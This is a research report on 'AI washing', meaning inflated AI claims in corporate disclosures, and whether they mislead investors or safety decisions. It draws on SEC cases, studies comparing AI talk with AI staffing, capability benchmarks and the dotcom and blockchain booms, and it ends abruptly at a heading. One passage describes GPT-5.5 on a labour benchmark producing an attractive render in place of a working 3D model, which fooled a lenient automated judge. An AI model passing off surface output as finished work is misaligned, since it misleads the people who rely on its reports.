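# Do inflated AI capability claims in corporate disclosures distort safety and investment decisions?

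## What counts as an inflated AI claim, and what would it mean for one to distort a decision?

AI washing means exaggerating or inventing a company's AI use, investment, or capability. The name echoes "greenwashing", the older practice of understating a product's environmental harm. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, attributes both to the fact that outsiders cannot easily check such claims, which companies can exploit.

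In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two investment advisers with lying about their AI. *It's called 'AI washing'* (Daniel, 2024) reports that Gary Gensler, the SEC's chairman at the time, said executives might expect talk of AI to lift their share price, which would give them a motive to exaggerate. There is more evidence on whether such talk does lift prices than on whether anything worse follows, because researchers have millions of share prices to study but only a handful of documented safety decisions.

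In this report, an inflated claim is a statement about AI that goes beyond what the company could support at the time. The definition leaves out intent because a careless company can exaggerate as badly as a dishonest one, and an investor who relies on the claim when buying loses the same amount either way.

### Where companies speak to investors

Disclosure means whatever a company tells investors. In the United States, most of it goes through five channels, and the checks on them differ considerably.

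The 10-K is the annual report that listed companies file with the SEC. The chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify it, and SEC staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. The outside auditor gives an opinion on the accounts but not on the pages that describe the company's technology. An 8-K reports a single event, such as a large contract or a new chief executive, usually within four business days. Companies also use it for earnings press releases, which carry lighter liability than a filed document.

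A company files an S-1 before it first sells shares to the public. It is the most strictly regulated of the five documents. SEC staff normally read it and send questions before the sale can go ahead. Buyers can sue over a material misstatement in it (one that a reasonable investor would care about) without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

Quarterly earnings calls are less constrained than filings, because no form tells managers what to cover in their prepared remarks or their answers to analysts. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025), a study of American public companies, uses calls rather than filings because managers have more discretion on them, and describes calls as free of direct regulatory constraint. That is true of the format, but the general ban on securities fraud still covers everything said on a call. An investor who sues under that ban has to show intent or recklessness, however,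 and a separate rule protects forecasts that come with proper warnings. Managers' greater freedom to exaggerate on calls also doesn't prove that they use it.

Private fundraising has the loosest disclosure rules. A start-up that raises money from venture funds files almost nothing about its technology. It makes its claims in slide decks and conversations, and the main safeguard is whatever checking the investors do themselves. The fraud ban still applies, but it is usually enforced only after the money has gone.

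### Four kinds of inflated claim

Inflated claims fall fairly naturally into four kinds, according to what is missing behind the words. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does not exist | An investment firm advertises a stock-picking AI that it never built | The company's code and system records |
| AI whose work people do | A shopping app sells automatic checkout while contractors type in the orders | Payroll and contractors' invoices |
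| Real AI with exaggerated performance | A vendor advertises 99% accuracy for a tool that manages 80% on customers' files | A test on agreed tasks |
| Vague plans presented as achievements | A retailer announces that AI "is transforming" its supply chain, on the strength of one pilot in one warehouse | Launch dates, user numbers, spending |

US authorities have brought cases over the two most blatant kinds of inflated claim. The investment adviser Delphia settled SEC charges that it had falsely claimed to pick investments with AI, and prosecutors allege that the shopping app Nate passed off human labour as automation.

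Elsayed instead sorts inflated AI claims into six types, by analogy with greenwashing. One type covers any overstated autonomy or capability, and Elsayed's example is a service with people in the loop that a company sells as fully autonomous and 99% accurate. The two claims in that example are worth separating because they harm different people. A service that people secretly run may work very well, but its investors are wrong about its costs. They paid for software that serves a million customers as cheaply as a thousand, and they own a business whose labour costs grow with its customers, much as a call centre's do. Overstated accuracy harms the users who rely on the output.

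Two more of Elsayed's types fit the table's categories. A token AI feature that changes no outcome is real AI with exaggerated performance, and undisclosed limitations can be part of any of the four kinds, so they are not a separate kind. Ethics pledges with no policy or audit behind them fall outside the table because they overstate a company's care, not its capability. Elsayed based the scheme on earlier literature and did not count cases, so it is a guide to what companies can do, not to how often they do it.

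Vague plans are the hardest of the four to identify. Li had a language model label each passage about AI as past, current or planned, and kept only the current ones for the main measure. This removes plans that managers describe as plans, but it can miss plans written in the present tense, which are the kind of inflated claim at issue. Vague plans are also hard to challenge in court, because courts treat vague praise as puffery, meaning talk that no reasonable investor relies on.

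### Why the date of a claim matters

AI capabilities improve so quickly that a claim can be wildly exaggerated one autumn and accurate the next. Results on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work, illustrate this pace.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, including 3D models, advertisements, floor plans and data analyses. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and input files and must produce the finished work. Three human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, which is high for a judgement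 about design work.

In October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate of six agents, at 2.5%, or about six projects. By mid-2026 the highest rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

If a company had told investors in October 2025 that its agent could finish two in five freelance projects to a client's standard, it would have overstated the best result then on record by a factor of about sixteen. A company that says the same about Fable 5.2 in late 2026 is reporting a test score. The later result does not make the earlier claim accurate, and the earlier investors would still have paid for a product that did not yet exist. A warning in an October 2025 filing that agents fail nearly all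 such projects would have been accurate, but a company that copied it unchanged into its next annual report would misinform investors by understating what agents can do.

A capability claim needs more than a date, because results also depend heavily on the set-up around the model. Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two software environments, and it scored 1.7% in one and 0.8% in the other. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it passed or the budget ran out. Some of the rise in scores since 2025 therefore comes from the set-up rather than the models. Results also depend on the measure used. The 2.5% of projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the money. A company could truthfully quote either percentage,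 and an investor would want to know which one it was.

An honest measurement can also produce an inflated claim. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it until it matched their verdicts on older models. On newer models it was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's where people passed 8.33%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and detecting this required opening the 3D model, which was crude and untextured. A company that relied on a judge like that could publish a pass rate more than double the rate human evaluators would give, and believe it. The claim would still be inflated under the definition above, because the company never checked the judge against people on the model it was selling.

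An accurate score can still be used to make an inflated claim. The index covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork and leaves out projects that need a team or live contact with the client, so "our agent automates 41% of remote work" would overstate a true result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, took the jump on the index as sufficient proof that the model can handle previously impossible tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. These findings are compatible because a model can complete two in five self-contained commissions without being able to do an employee's job, though Hong tested only one employer's work.

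### What it takes to distort a decision

An inflated claim can be false, even scandalous, and change nothing. For it to distort a decision, three things have to happen in a chain:

1. **Belief.** Someone takes the claim to be true, or at least truer than it is.
2. **Change.** That person decides differently because of it.
3. **Harm.** The result is worse than it would have been with accurate information.

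Suppose an insurer tells investors that its software settles 90% of insurance claims without staff, when the real figure is 40%. The statement distorts an investor's decision only if the investor believes it, decides differently because of it, and does worse as a result. Analysts who have seen similar software elsewhere may not believe it and assume 40% instead. An index fund may believe it, but the fund buys the insurer's shares whatever the insurer announces. A pension fund might believe it, buy because of it, and still do no worse than it would have done otherwise, perhaps because the price never rose or because the insurer was a sound business anyway.

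The harm link compares what happened with what would have happened if the company had reported accurately, rather than said nothing. An insurer that truthfully reported 40% might have attracted some investors too, so only the difference between the two outcomes counts as distortion. Researchers can't observe the outcome under accurate reporting and have to estimate it, which makes harm much harder to establish than belief. An investor who overpays for existing shares transfers money to the seller, which is unfair but doesn't change the economy's total resources. Misallocation, meaning that capital goes to a worse use than it would have if investors had known the truth, requires something more, such as new money flowing to the company that exaggerated.

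The same chain applies to safety. A factory manager who reads that a vision system detects every person near a press might remove the physical guard, and a worker could lose a hand. A developer of advanced AI that hears a rival is far ahead might cut its own testing short. The rival may have meant its claim only for investors, but other people read disclosures too.

An inflated claim distorts a decision only if all the links hold at once. To illustrate with made-up fractions, if half of inflated claims were believed, half of those changed a decision, and half of the changed decisions turned out worse, only one claim in eight would distort anything. Strong evidence that people believe inflated claims can therefore coexist with weak evidence of harm. Later sections test each link, first for investors and then for safety.

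A legal finding cannot replace this test. Materiality depends on whether a reasonable investor would care about a statement, so a company can break the law with a claim that no actual investor acted on. Puffery can influence buyers and still be lawful.

### How an event study works

Much of the evidence on belief comes from event studies. An event study measures how far a share price moved on a piece of news beyond what the market's movement would predict. The researcher first takes a stretch of ordinary trading days before the news, often several months, and fits a line between the share's daily return and the market's. Suppose the share has typically moved 1.25% for every 1% move in the market. On the day the company announces an AI product the market rises 0.8%, so the usual link predicts a rise of 1%. The share actually rises 4%. The difference, 3%, is the abnormal return:

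abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market = 4% − 1% = 3%

News can leak early, and investors can react to it slowly, so researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days. If the abnormal return was 0.5% the day before the announcement, 3% on the day and −1% the day after, the cumulative abnormal return is 2.5%.

One company's share price move is weak evidence of an announcement's effect, because share prices move for no visible reason. If a share's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 2%, a 3% jump is unremarkable. Averaging over 100 unrelated announcements reduces that standard deviation to about 0.2%, so an average jump of 3% would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But when AI shares all rise together on the same afternoon, 100 announcements may amount to far fewer independent ones.

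The method has limits that more data cannot fix. It cannot separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together, which is a serious problem for earnings calls, where managers talk about AI and report profits within the same hour. It cannot distinguish true claims from false ones, since investors who believe a claim will bid up the share price either way. Nor does a 3% jump show that investors were wrong, because the product may be worth that much. Following the share price for longer helps a little, and Li does so for 180 trading days after each announcement, but much else happens to a company in that time.

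When a regulator accuses a company of inventing its AI, the share price fall also reflects expected fines, legal bills and doubt about everything else the managers have told investors, so it can be much larger than the amount the false claim had added to the price. Private companies can't be studied this way because they have no daily share price.

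## How do researchers measure overstatement, and how common is it?

Companies rarely share the code, payroll or test results that researchers would need to check an AI claim directly. Researchers instead compare how much a company says about AI (its "AI talk") with outside evidence of what it does (its "AI walk"). They measure talk from text and usually measure walk by the share of staff in AI jobs. A company with a lot of talk and little walk may be exaggerating, or it may be buying its AI from someone else.

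Li makes this comparison for American public companies in more detail than most, and later researchers have borrowed from the design.

### From an earnings call to a score

Managers' vocabulary changes quickly, so a fixed list of AI terms would miss many that they use. Li therefore trains a separate word-embedding model on each year's earnings calls. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. For each year, Li keeps the 100 terms whose lists are closest to that of "AI". Terms for generative AI become prominent only in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

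These terms locate passages about AI but reveal little about what the manager is claiming. Li gives the passages to ChatGPT with eight questions and keeps those that meet four conditions: the company is actively investing in AI, it isn't outsourcing the work, the work needs AI skills from employees, and the initiative is current. What remains should be talk that a company can back only by employing people. Each transcript then gets a score:

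AI talk = (sum over AI terms of similarity to "AI" × number of uses) ÷ total words × 100

Suppose a manager's prepared remarks run to 5,000 words and include "machine learning" three times, with a similarity of 0.8, and "deep learning" twice, with a similarity of 0.7. The sum is 2.4 + 1.4 = 3.8, and the score is 0.076. That is higher than 95% of the scores in Li's sample, at least three-quarters of which are zero. The measure is coarse, because five phrases can move a company from zero to the top 5%.

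The walk measure uses employment histories from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles workers' résumés. Li counts a job as an AI job if its description contains at least one of that year's AI terms:

AI walk = AI jobs ÷ all jobs with descriptions in the previous quarter × 100

The median is 0.04%, or about one AI job in every 2,400. The mean is 0.39%, because a few companies employ many more.

Li leaves out the information and technology industries to study companies that use AI rather than sell it. Li also requires companies to have at least 100 employees in the data and at least one mention of AI on an earnings call, which leaves 721 companies and 20,135 firm-quarters (one company in one quarter) from 2016 to mid-2024. The sample therefore provides no evidence about start-ups, which hold no public earnings calls, or about software companies, which probably have the most to gain from exaggerating.

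### Talk predicts hiring across companies but not within them

Li then tests whether a company's talk about AI in each of the past eight quarters predicts its current share of AI staff. Without further controls, the coefficients for talk two to eight quarters earlier are all positive and statistically significant, and the largest is about 0.11. This means that if one company talks about AI one standard deviation more than another, its AI staff share is up to about a tenth of a standard deviation higher a year or two later.

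The relationship disappears once Li adds firm fixed effects, which compare each company only with itself over time. All eight coefficients fall to between −0.004 and 0.005, and none is significant.

Two invented companies show how both results can be true. An insurer mentions AI six times on a typical call, and 2% of its staff work on AI. A furniture retailer mentions AI once, and 0.1% of its staff work on AI. Both companies then double their mentions, but two years later their shares of AI staff are unchanged. The number of mentions still correctly indicates which company has the larger share, but the increase in mentions didn't predict growth in that share at either company. Large, well-funded companies tend both to talk about AI and to employ people who build it, and Li attributes much of the link across companies to lasting traits like these.

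Li's null result comes from fairly precise estimates. Their margins of error rule out an effect larger than about 0.015 standard deviations for any single quarter's talk, which is under 0.02 percentage points of the workforce. The result is still open to the objection that firm fixed effects remove the differences between companies, where most of the reliable information is. The AI share of staff changes so slowly that the model explains 93% of its variation with the fixed effects and 29% without them. The remaining variation in the talk score comes mostly from a few stray phrases from one quarter to the next, and this kind of noise pushes coefficients towards zero even when a real relationship exists. In a second test, Li replaces AI staff with hires of people named on AI patents. Within companies, more talk precedes slightly fewer such hires, which noise alone would not produce.

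Before 2019, talk did predict AI staffing within the same company, with significant coefficients of 0.04 to 0.06 at five of the eight lags. Afterwards, none is significant. Li interprets this as a growing gap between claims and follow-through. But the early period is short. Each observation requires eight earlier quarters of talk and the calls start in 2016, so the staffing data can hardly begin before 2018.

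In January 2026 Li presented a newer version as a conference poster. It defines talk as forward-looking plans for in-house AI, where the 2025 paper kept only current initiatives. It also uses a language model to check the job descriptions and keep only roles that contribute to in-house AI development. The new definition of talk suits the test better, since a plan to build AI is a claim about future staff. The main result is still that talk does not predict later AI staffing within a company.

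### Do executives with more to gain talk more?

If managers exaggerate to lift the share price, those who gain most from a higher price should exaggerate most. Li tests this using delta, the dollar change in a chief executive's wealth when the company's share price rises by 1%. For example, a chief executive who holds $500 million of shares has a delta of $5 million. Li compares companies in the top fifth for delta with those in the bottom fifth, before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

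After ChatGPT's release, talk rose by 0.946 standard deviations more at the high-delta companies, or 0.878 with controls for size, cash, research spending and similar traits. The share of AI staff rose by 0.070 more, which is statistically significant, or by 0.035 with the controls, which is not. The gap between talk and walk did not move differently in the two groups in the four quarters before the release, which makes it less likely that they were already diverging.

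Standard deviations make the result for AI staffing (the "walk") look smaller than it is, because a few companies with many AI staff raise the standard deviation. In the full sample, 0.070 standard deviations is about 0.09 percentage points of the workforce, roughly a fifth of the average company's AI share. The equivalent rise in talk is about five times the average talk score. Executives with more at stake raised talk far more than staffing, but their companies may also have done some hiring.

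The test supports a motive but does not prove one. A chief executive with a very large delta usually runs a valuable company, and ChatGPT may have mattered more to such companies. Li controls for size, but large companies may still have had more to announce. The data also stop six quarters after ChatGPT's release, so a company that began an AI project in early 2024 and hired for it in 2025 counts as having talked about AI without acting on it.

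### Studies that find disclosure informative

Other researchers have found that AI disclosures give investors real information. Cao, Liu and colleagues, in *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, study American annual reports from 2010 to 2023. They built a keyword list by reading reports and extended it until it agreed with human readers 99% of the time. They then gave ChatGPT the 400 words on either side of each keyword and asked whether the passage concerned the use of AI, and for what purpose. The share of companies that disclosed something about AI rose from 2.36% in 2010 to 20.02% in 2023.

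Each extra percentage point of AI staff raised a company's probability of disclosure by 0.6 percentage points, from which Cao and colleagues conclude that disclosure is not superficial. Their abstract describes the staffing data as job postings, but the text describes the share of employees whose résumés list AI skills. The effect is small. A company where 5% of employees have AI skills would be only three percentage points more likely to disclose than one with none, and few companies outside technology come near 5%.

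They also found that companies that disclosed AI had faster growth in sales, employment, capital investment and research spending the next year, even after allowing for the share of AI staff. This is useful to investors forecasting growth, but it doesn't verify any claim about AI, because companies that expect to grow may also tend to describe themselves as innovative.

The disagreement with Li is smaller than it first appears. Cao and colleagues examine whether a company discloses anything about AI, and the traits they link to disclosure, such as size, age and valuation, mostly differ between companies. Li also finds a positive link when comparing companies with one another. Cao and colleagues include companies that sell AI products, which have AI staff and a good reason to describe them. Their results don't imply that a company that doubles its AI talk will hire more AI staff.

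Soto's *Research in Commotion* (2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, instead measures how closely a company's earnings call resembles current computer science research. Soto used a language model to turn the abstracts of each year's 100 most cited computer science papers, and each response on a call, into lists of 384 numbers that represent their meaning. A call's score is the average similarity between its responses and the abstracts from the previous three years. A manager who describes fine-tuning a transformer on the company's own data scores high, and one who promises an "AI-powered future" should score lower.

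Unlike in a keyword count, a buzzword alone adds little to the research-based score. When Soto added a separate count of the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" to one test, the research-based score was still associated with a higher market valuation, but the phrase count was not. After a sharp rise in the score, growth in capital spending stayed higher for about a year. Industries whose scores grew most after ChatGPT's release also reported more AI adoption in a 2024 Census Bureau survey. Soto found no significant effect on employment or productivity.

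Because Li counts people and Soto counts money, their findings are consistent if many companies spend their AI budgets on servers and software rather than engineers. One weakness of the score is that it rewards technical language, which a manager can learn without building anything.

### How well are the Chinese scores validated?

Wen and Guo have published two studies of companies listed in mainland China that analyze more than text. In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), they multiply the density of AI keywords in company documents by an exaggeration factor. A vision-language model, which can read pictures as well as text, assigns this factor by comparing charts and slides with the words beside them. A diagram of a real system with performance figures scores near zero, and a stock image beside grand claims scores near one. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human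 readers' scores on 500 documents.

That is good agreement about whether pictures match words, but not about whether the words are true. A company with accurate claims but poor graphics could score badly. The measure of action has a similar problem. It combines the share of patents that cover inventions rather than minor designs, the growth of software and similar intangible assets, and the share of pay that goes to research staff. None of these isolates AI, so a drug company with many chemists and strong patents would score high without owning any AI models.

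Even so, the results repeat Li's pattern. When Wen and Guo compare about 2,300 companies with one another, more talk predicts more investment, with coefficients from 0.052 down to 0.021 over the next four quarters. When they compare each company with itself over time, the coefficients are 0.003 or less. Among companies that find it hard to borrow, more talk is followed by less investment. Getting the same result in another country with different measures gives Li's finding some support, although two imperfect measures of different things would also tend to show no relationship.

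In the other, more ambitious study, *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, Wen and Guo (2026) build a dataset of 88,412 firm-quarters of reports, images and video to train a detector. They first mark as suspect any company in the top quarter of its industry for AI disclosure and the bottom quarter for AI investment. Six experts, two of them former enforcement officers of China's securities regulator, then review 6,000 suspect cases and 2,000 others, with high agreement. Wen and Guo compare the labels with 1,247 firm-quarters in which the regulator had confirmed a violation in AI disclosure. They report that the labels catch 91.3% of these and that 87.6% of labelled cases are correct.

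Checking against enforcement records is the best kind of validation available, but these figures are hard to reconcile. If the labels identified 91.3% of 1,247 violations, they identified about 1,140. If those were 87.6% of everything labelled, the total would be about 1,300 cases, yet the initial rule marked 21,847. Either the precision figure comes from a much smaller set, or the experts cleared nearly all the suspects. Enforcement records are also a poor guide to false alarms, because a company that the regulator never investigated may still be dishonest.

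### Where the measures go wrong

The most serious problem is that companies can buy AI instead of building it. A retailer that licenses a language model may transform its customer service without hiring any AI engineers. Li tries to exclude such cases by dropping passages in which a company says it outsources the work, but this works only if the manager mentions the outsourcing. If a manager says "we are deploying AI across our stores" without naming the supplier, the company stays in the sample even though it has no AI staff.

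Companies' talk about AI may have stopped predicting hiring around 2019 because they began to exaggerate more, or because they began to buy AI rather than build it. Cloud services made buying much easier over the same years, and I don't see how staffing data alone could separate the two explanations.

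## What happened when companies attached themselves to earlier technology booms?

Staffing data can't show whether AI talk has become emptier, but empty talk can still cost investors money if share prices respond to it. The dotcom boom of the late 1990s and the blockchain boom of 2017 are over, so we can check how prices responded to similar talk about earlier technologies and what happened next. There is strong evidence that prices jumped and weaker evidence on whether the gains lasted, but none of it concerns safety.

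### Dotcom names

Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that took dotcom names between June 1998 and July 1999. Almost all of them were tiny, and their shares traded over the counter, through dealers rather than on a major exchange. A 50-cent share can move 10% because a dealer changes a quote by a nickel, so a broad market index is a poor guide to how it would have moved without news of the name change. Cooper and colleagues instead compared the companies with others that had similar share prices.

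Abnormal returns averaged 53% over the five days around the announcement and about 74% over ten days. Announcements made in the same hot market are not independent, but an average this large across 95 companies is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Cooper and colleagues also sorted the companies by how much internet business they had, and found similar announcement gains across the groups. They concluded that a mere association with the internet was enough to raise a company's share price. The data fit that conclusion, but there is another possible explanation. A company with no internet business that takes a dotcom name may also be announcing that it plans to start one, which is bigger news than the same name change at a company already online. The gains could be similar because investors ignored how much internet business each company had, or because the two kinds of news happened to be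 worth about the same. The first explanation seems likelier to me, because a 74% gain is large for news of a plan.

Cooper and colleagues' more surprising claim, that the gains were permanent, is based on only 120 days of share prices after the announcements. They found no downward drift in that time, but even for the companies that changed their names in July 1999, the period ended by about January 2000, before the Nasdaq index peaked in March. The study therefore cannot show whether the gains survived the crash.

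The average also combines companies with very different returns. Those with some internet business before the name change lost 74% after the announcement, which roughly cancels the initial gain, while the ten with none gained another 243%. Taken at face value, investors favored the companies with no internet business.

An average of ten very cheap shares can't support that conclusion. If nine of them had fallen by 74% and one had risen by 3,096%, the average would still be 243%, and penny shares do occasionally multiply like that. The result shows that shares in a company with no internet business could keep rising, but not that they usually did. The median would have been more informative.

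Adding up daily returns also overstates the gains on shares this volatile. A share that goes from 10 cents to 20 and back to 10 has risen 100% and then fallen 50%, which adds up to a gain of 50% even though its owner has made nothing. A comparison group with similar prices removes some of this bias, but only to the extent that its shares are as volatile as those of the companies in the news.

### Dropping the name

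After the market turned in 2000, companies began to remove dotcom from their names. Cooper, Khorana and colleagues (2005) studied these reversals in *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn*. According to Rau's summary in *Name Changes*, few companies still added a dotcom name, many more deleted one, and those that deleted one had abnormal returns of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement.

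Investors rewarded companies for adopting a dotcom name in the boom and for abandoning it in the bust. Both gains are easier to explain by the name's popularity than by its effect on the underlying business. *When Good Names Go Bad* (Glynn and Marquis, 2004) found the same change in public perceptions, with dotcom names quickly losing their legitimacy after the crash.

Other news can come out during a sixty-day window, however, and a company that drops ".com" may also be changing its business. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported on GPN, a year-old company that had changed its name after expanding beyond its website. Its chief executive said the change had helped it win more clients in a few weeks than in the previous three months. GPN had also lost $1.5 million since its founding, and its revenue for the first nine months of the year was only $138,932. If the chief executive was right,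 even a cosmetic change can affect a company's business, because customers respond to names too.

Rau and two colleagues also found that name changes affected how much people invested in mutual funds. Funds that renamed themselves to match a popular investment style, or to escape an unpopular one, had excess outflows of about 5% in the year before the change and excess inflows of 30% in the year after, though their performance did not improve. These flows are better evidence of changed decisions than a jump in share price, which can happen with very little trading.

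### Long Blockchain

Bitcoin runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions shared by many computers. Bitcoin's price rose from about $900 in January 2017 to over $19,500 that December, and companies with no history in the field announced blockchain plans.

The best-known example is Long Island Iced Tea Corp., a small drinks company that announced on 21 December 2017 that it was "shifting its primary corporate focus" to blockchain and would become Long Blockchain Corp. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2021) against three people who allegedly traded on or leaked the news, the share price rose as much as 388% that day and closed up more than 180%, at $6.91. Anyone who bought at the peak had lost about two-fifths of their money by the close.

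The company had not claimed to own any technology. Its press release warned that "there can be no assurance" it would develop any or make money from it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *SEC Delists the Iced Tea Company That Added Blockchain to Its Name* (2021). The warning was accurate, but the share price still rose. Some buyers may have believed in the new business, while others may have expected only to resell their shares at a higher price an hour later. Researchers cannot separate these two groups with an event study, so a price jump is weaker evidence that investors believed in the business than it seems.

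Nasdaq moved to delist the company in 2018, saying it had made statements designed to mislead investors. The SEC ended the registration of its shares in February 2021. Its stated reason was that the company had stopped filing reports, though it also noted that the blockchain business "never became operational", as Newsday reported. The SEC's lawsuit concerned insider trading. One defendant, Gannon Giguiere, bought 35,000 shares the day before the announcement and sold them within two hours of it, for a profit of $162,500. The SEC (2024) later obtained a judgment requiring him to pay $325,000, and he did not admit the allegations. His profit came from the people who bought his shares, so it was a transfer between investors and not, by itself, misallocation.

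The shoe company Allbirds would later make a similar turn to AI.

### Was Long Blockchain typical?

Cheng, De Franco and colleagues (2019), in *Riding the Blockchain Mania*, searched every 8-K from January 2009 to June 2018 for mentions of blockchain, Bitcoin or cryptocurrency. They found 736 filings by 224 companies, of which 82 had the data they needed. They labelled each company's first such filing "speculative" if it revealed no real commitment or track record, for instance a vague plan or a new board member with blockchain experience, and "existing" if it described something more solid, such as a product or an acquisition. In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Riding the Mania of Blockchain*, they report that 77% of the companies were speculative.

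Shares in the speculative companies rose in the seven days around the filing and lost most of the gain within 30 days. Shares in the existing companies barely moved, probably because investors already knew about their projects. The speculative companies' gains were larger when Bitcoin was rising.

The labels were based on the same text that was available to investors. Investors could see from it that these plans were thin, yet the shares still rose. Better disclosure may therefore help less than one would hope, at least with vague plans, the fourth kind of inflated claim described earlier. False statements about existing technology are different because readers could not have detected them from the filing.

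Autore, Clarke and Jiang (2021), in *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?*, measured how stock prices responded to the first public news, from any source, of a company's blockchain investment. Prices rose by about 13% on average, then lost part of that gain over three months. When the investment was at an advanced stage, or later financial statements confirmed it, the initial gain was larger and there was little or no reversal.

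CXO Advisory's *Stock Returns Around Blockchain Investment Announcements* summarises a more detailed May 2019 draft of the study, which covers 207 American companies. The draft measures buy-and-hold abnormal returns, meaning an owner's return over the whole period minus the return on a benchmark, so it avoids the problem with adding up daily returns.

| Companies or announcements | Abnormal return by day 5 | By day 65 |
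|---|---|---|
| Advanced investment | 32% | 18% |
| Preliminary investment | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| Major media covered the news | 31% | 5.1% |
| No major media coverage | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| After a strong month for Bitcoin | 37% | 6.0% |
| After a weak month for Bitcoin | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Cheapest third of shares | 39% | 15% |
| Most expensive third of shares | −0.4% | −1.3% |

All returns are measured from five trading days before the news. Media coverage and a rising Bitcoin price were associated with a much larger jump, but the difference had almost disappeared after 65 trading days. More substantive investments were associated with a larger jump that partly lasted. Even the advanced investments lost 14 of the 32 percentage points they had gained, though, which is hard to reconcile with "little or no reversal" unless the figures changed between the draft and publication. CXO Advisory also warns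 that a sample of 207 companies is too small for so many subdivisions, some of which will differ by chance.

Checking a company's claims against its later accounts is a particularly awkward test, because investors could not see those accounts at the time. The share price may also affect whether the claims come true. A company whose shares have doubled can sell new ones and use the money to build what it promised, while one whose shares fell back may drop the project.

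In *I am a blockchain too*, Cahill and colleagues (2020) collected the largest sample, 713 blockchain announcements from around the world. The average abnormal return was about 5% on the day of the announcement, and it was larger for American companies, small companies and speculative announcements. They suggest that investors confused blockchain with Bitcoin and treated Bitcoin's price as a forecast for the technology, though they accept that some third factor could have moved both Bitcoin's price and the share prices. American announcements made in an 8-K filing had about the same returns as other American ones, so the heavier legal liability of a filing seems to have made no difference to how much investors would pay.

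Findings differ on whether investors could tell substance from hype on the day of an announcement. Cahill et al. and Cheng et al. found larger gains for speculative announcements, while Autore et al. found larger gains for credible ones. Part of the difference probably comes from which events the studies chose. A company with a working product may first mention it in an 8-K months after the press did, so the filing contains little news.

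The average gain also tends to shrink as the sample grows. *How Much Is Blockchain Related News Worth?* (Ji and Jiang, 2023) found a gain of 81% over two days, but for only 23 American companies, identified through news services such as Bloomberg and Reuters. Tiny companies whose shares did not move are much less likely to make the news. The paper also shows that summed returns can be very misleading. Companies that changed their names with no blockchain business behind them "lost" 172% between days 61 and 250, although a share cannot lose more than 100%. I would put more weight on the 5% as an estimate of an ordinary announcement's value, and treat the larger figures as evidence about small companies at the height of the boom.

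### What the companies delivered

Cioroianu, Corbet and Larkin (2021), in *The differential impact of corporate blockchain-development as conditioned by sentiment*, examined 156 corporate blockchain announcements from January 2017 to July 2019 and found no evidence that any of the projects had been delivered. That probably isn't true of all corporate blockchain projects. Ali, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of blockchain technology initiatives on firms' market value*, mention a Walmart experiment that cut the time to trace a packet of sliced mangoes from seven days to 2.2 seconds. The American companies in their sample gained about 7% in market value over the two days of the announcement. But when Ali and colleagues compared companies that announced blockchain projects with similar companies that had not, they found no significant long-run improvement in operating performance.

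Cioroianu and colleagues estimate that the speculative companies with no technology background also became 1.7 percentage points more likely to default within a year. They argue that rating agencies missed this added risk. The estimate comes from a model that uses the companies' debts and finances, not from a count of actual defaults, and companies that were already struggling may have been the most likely to try blockchain.

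Hype during the 2017 cryptocurrency boom did not always predict how a company would turn out. Riot Blockchain was previously Bioptix, a company with veterinary patents, and it paid more than $11 million for Bitcoin mining equipment reportedly worth about $2 million. It still became one of the largest Bitcoin miners in the United States.

### Why the two booms seem to differ on reversal

Blockchain gains faded within weeks, but dotcom gains apparently did not. Most of the difference may come from when the study periods ended. The dotcom period ended before the crash. Blockchain filings were concentrated in the last quarter of 2017, just as Bitcoin peaked, so for many companies the 30 days after the filing overlapped with Bitcoin's fall. Subtracting the general market's return does not correct for this, because the general market did not crash with Bitcoin. If Cheng and colleagues had studied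 filings from a period that ended a year before the peak, they might have found permanent gains too.

The method probably contributes as well. Cheng et al. and Autore et al. used buy-and-hold returns, while the dotcom study used cumulative returns, which can overstate what owners of volatile shares earned. The ability to bet against the shares also matters. To profit from a fall, a trader has to borrow shares and sell them, which is difficult and expensive for tiny over-the-counter companies. Sceptics who can't do this can only stay away, so the price reflects the views of the enthusiasts.

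The evidence can't separate these explanations. Testing them would require the dotcom companies' prices through 2001, their buy-and-hold returns, and a count of those that stopped trading.

### What should carry over to AI

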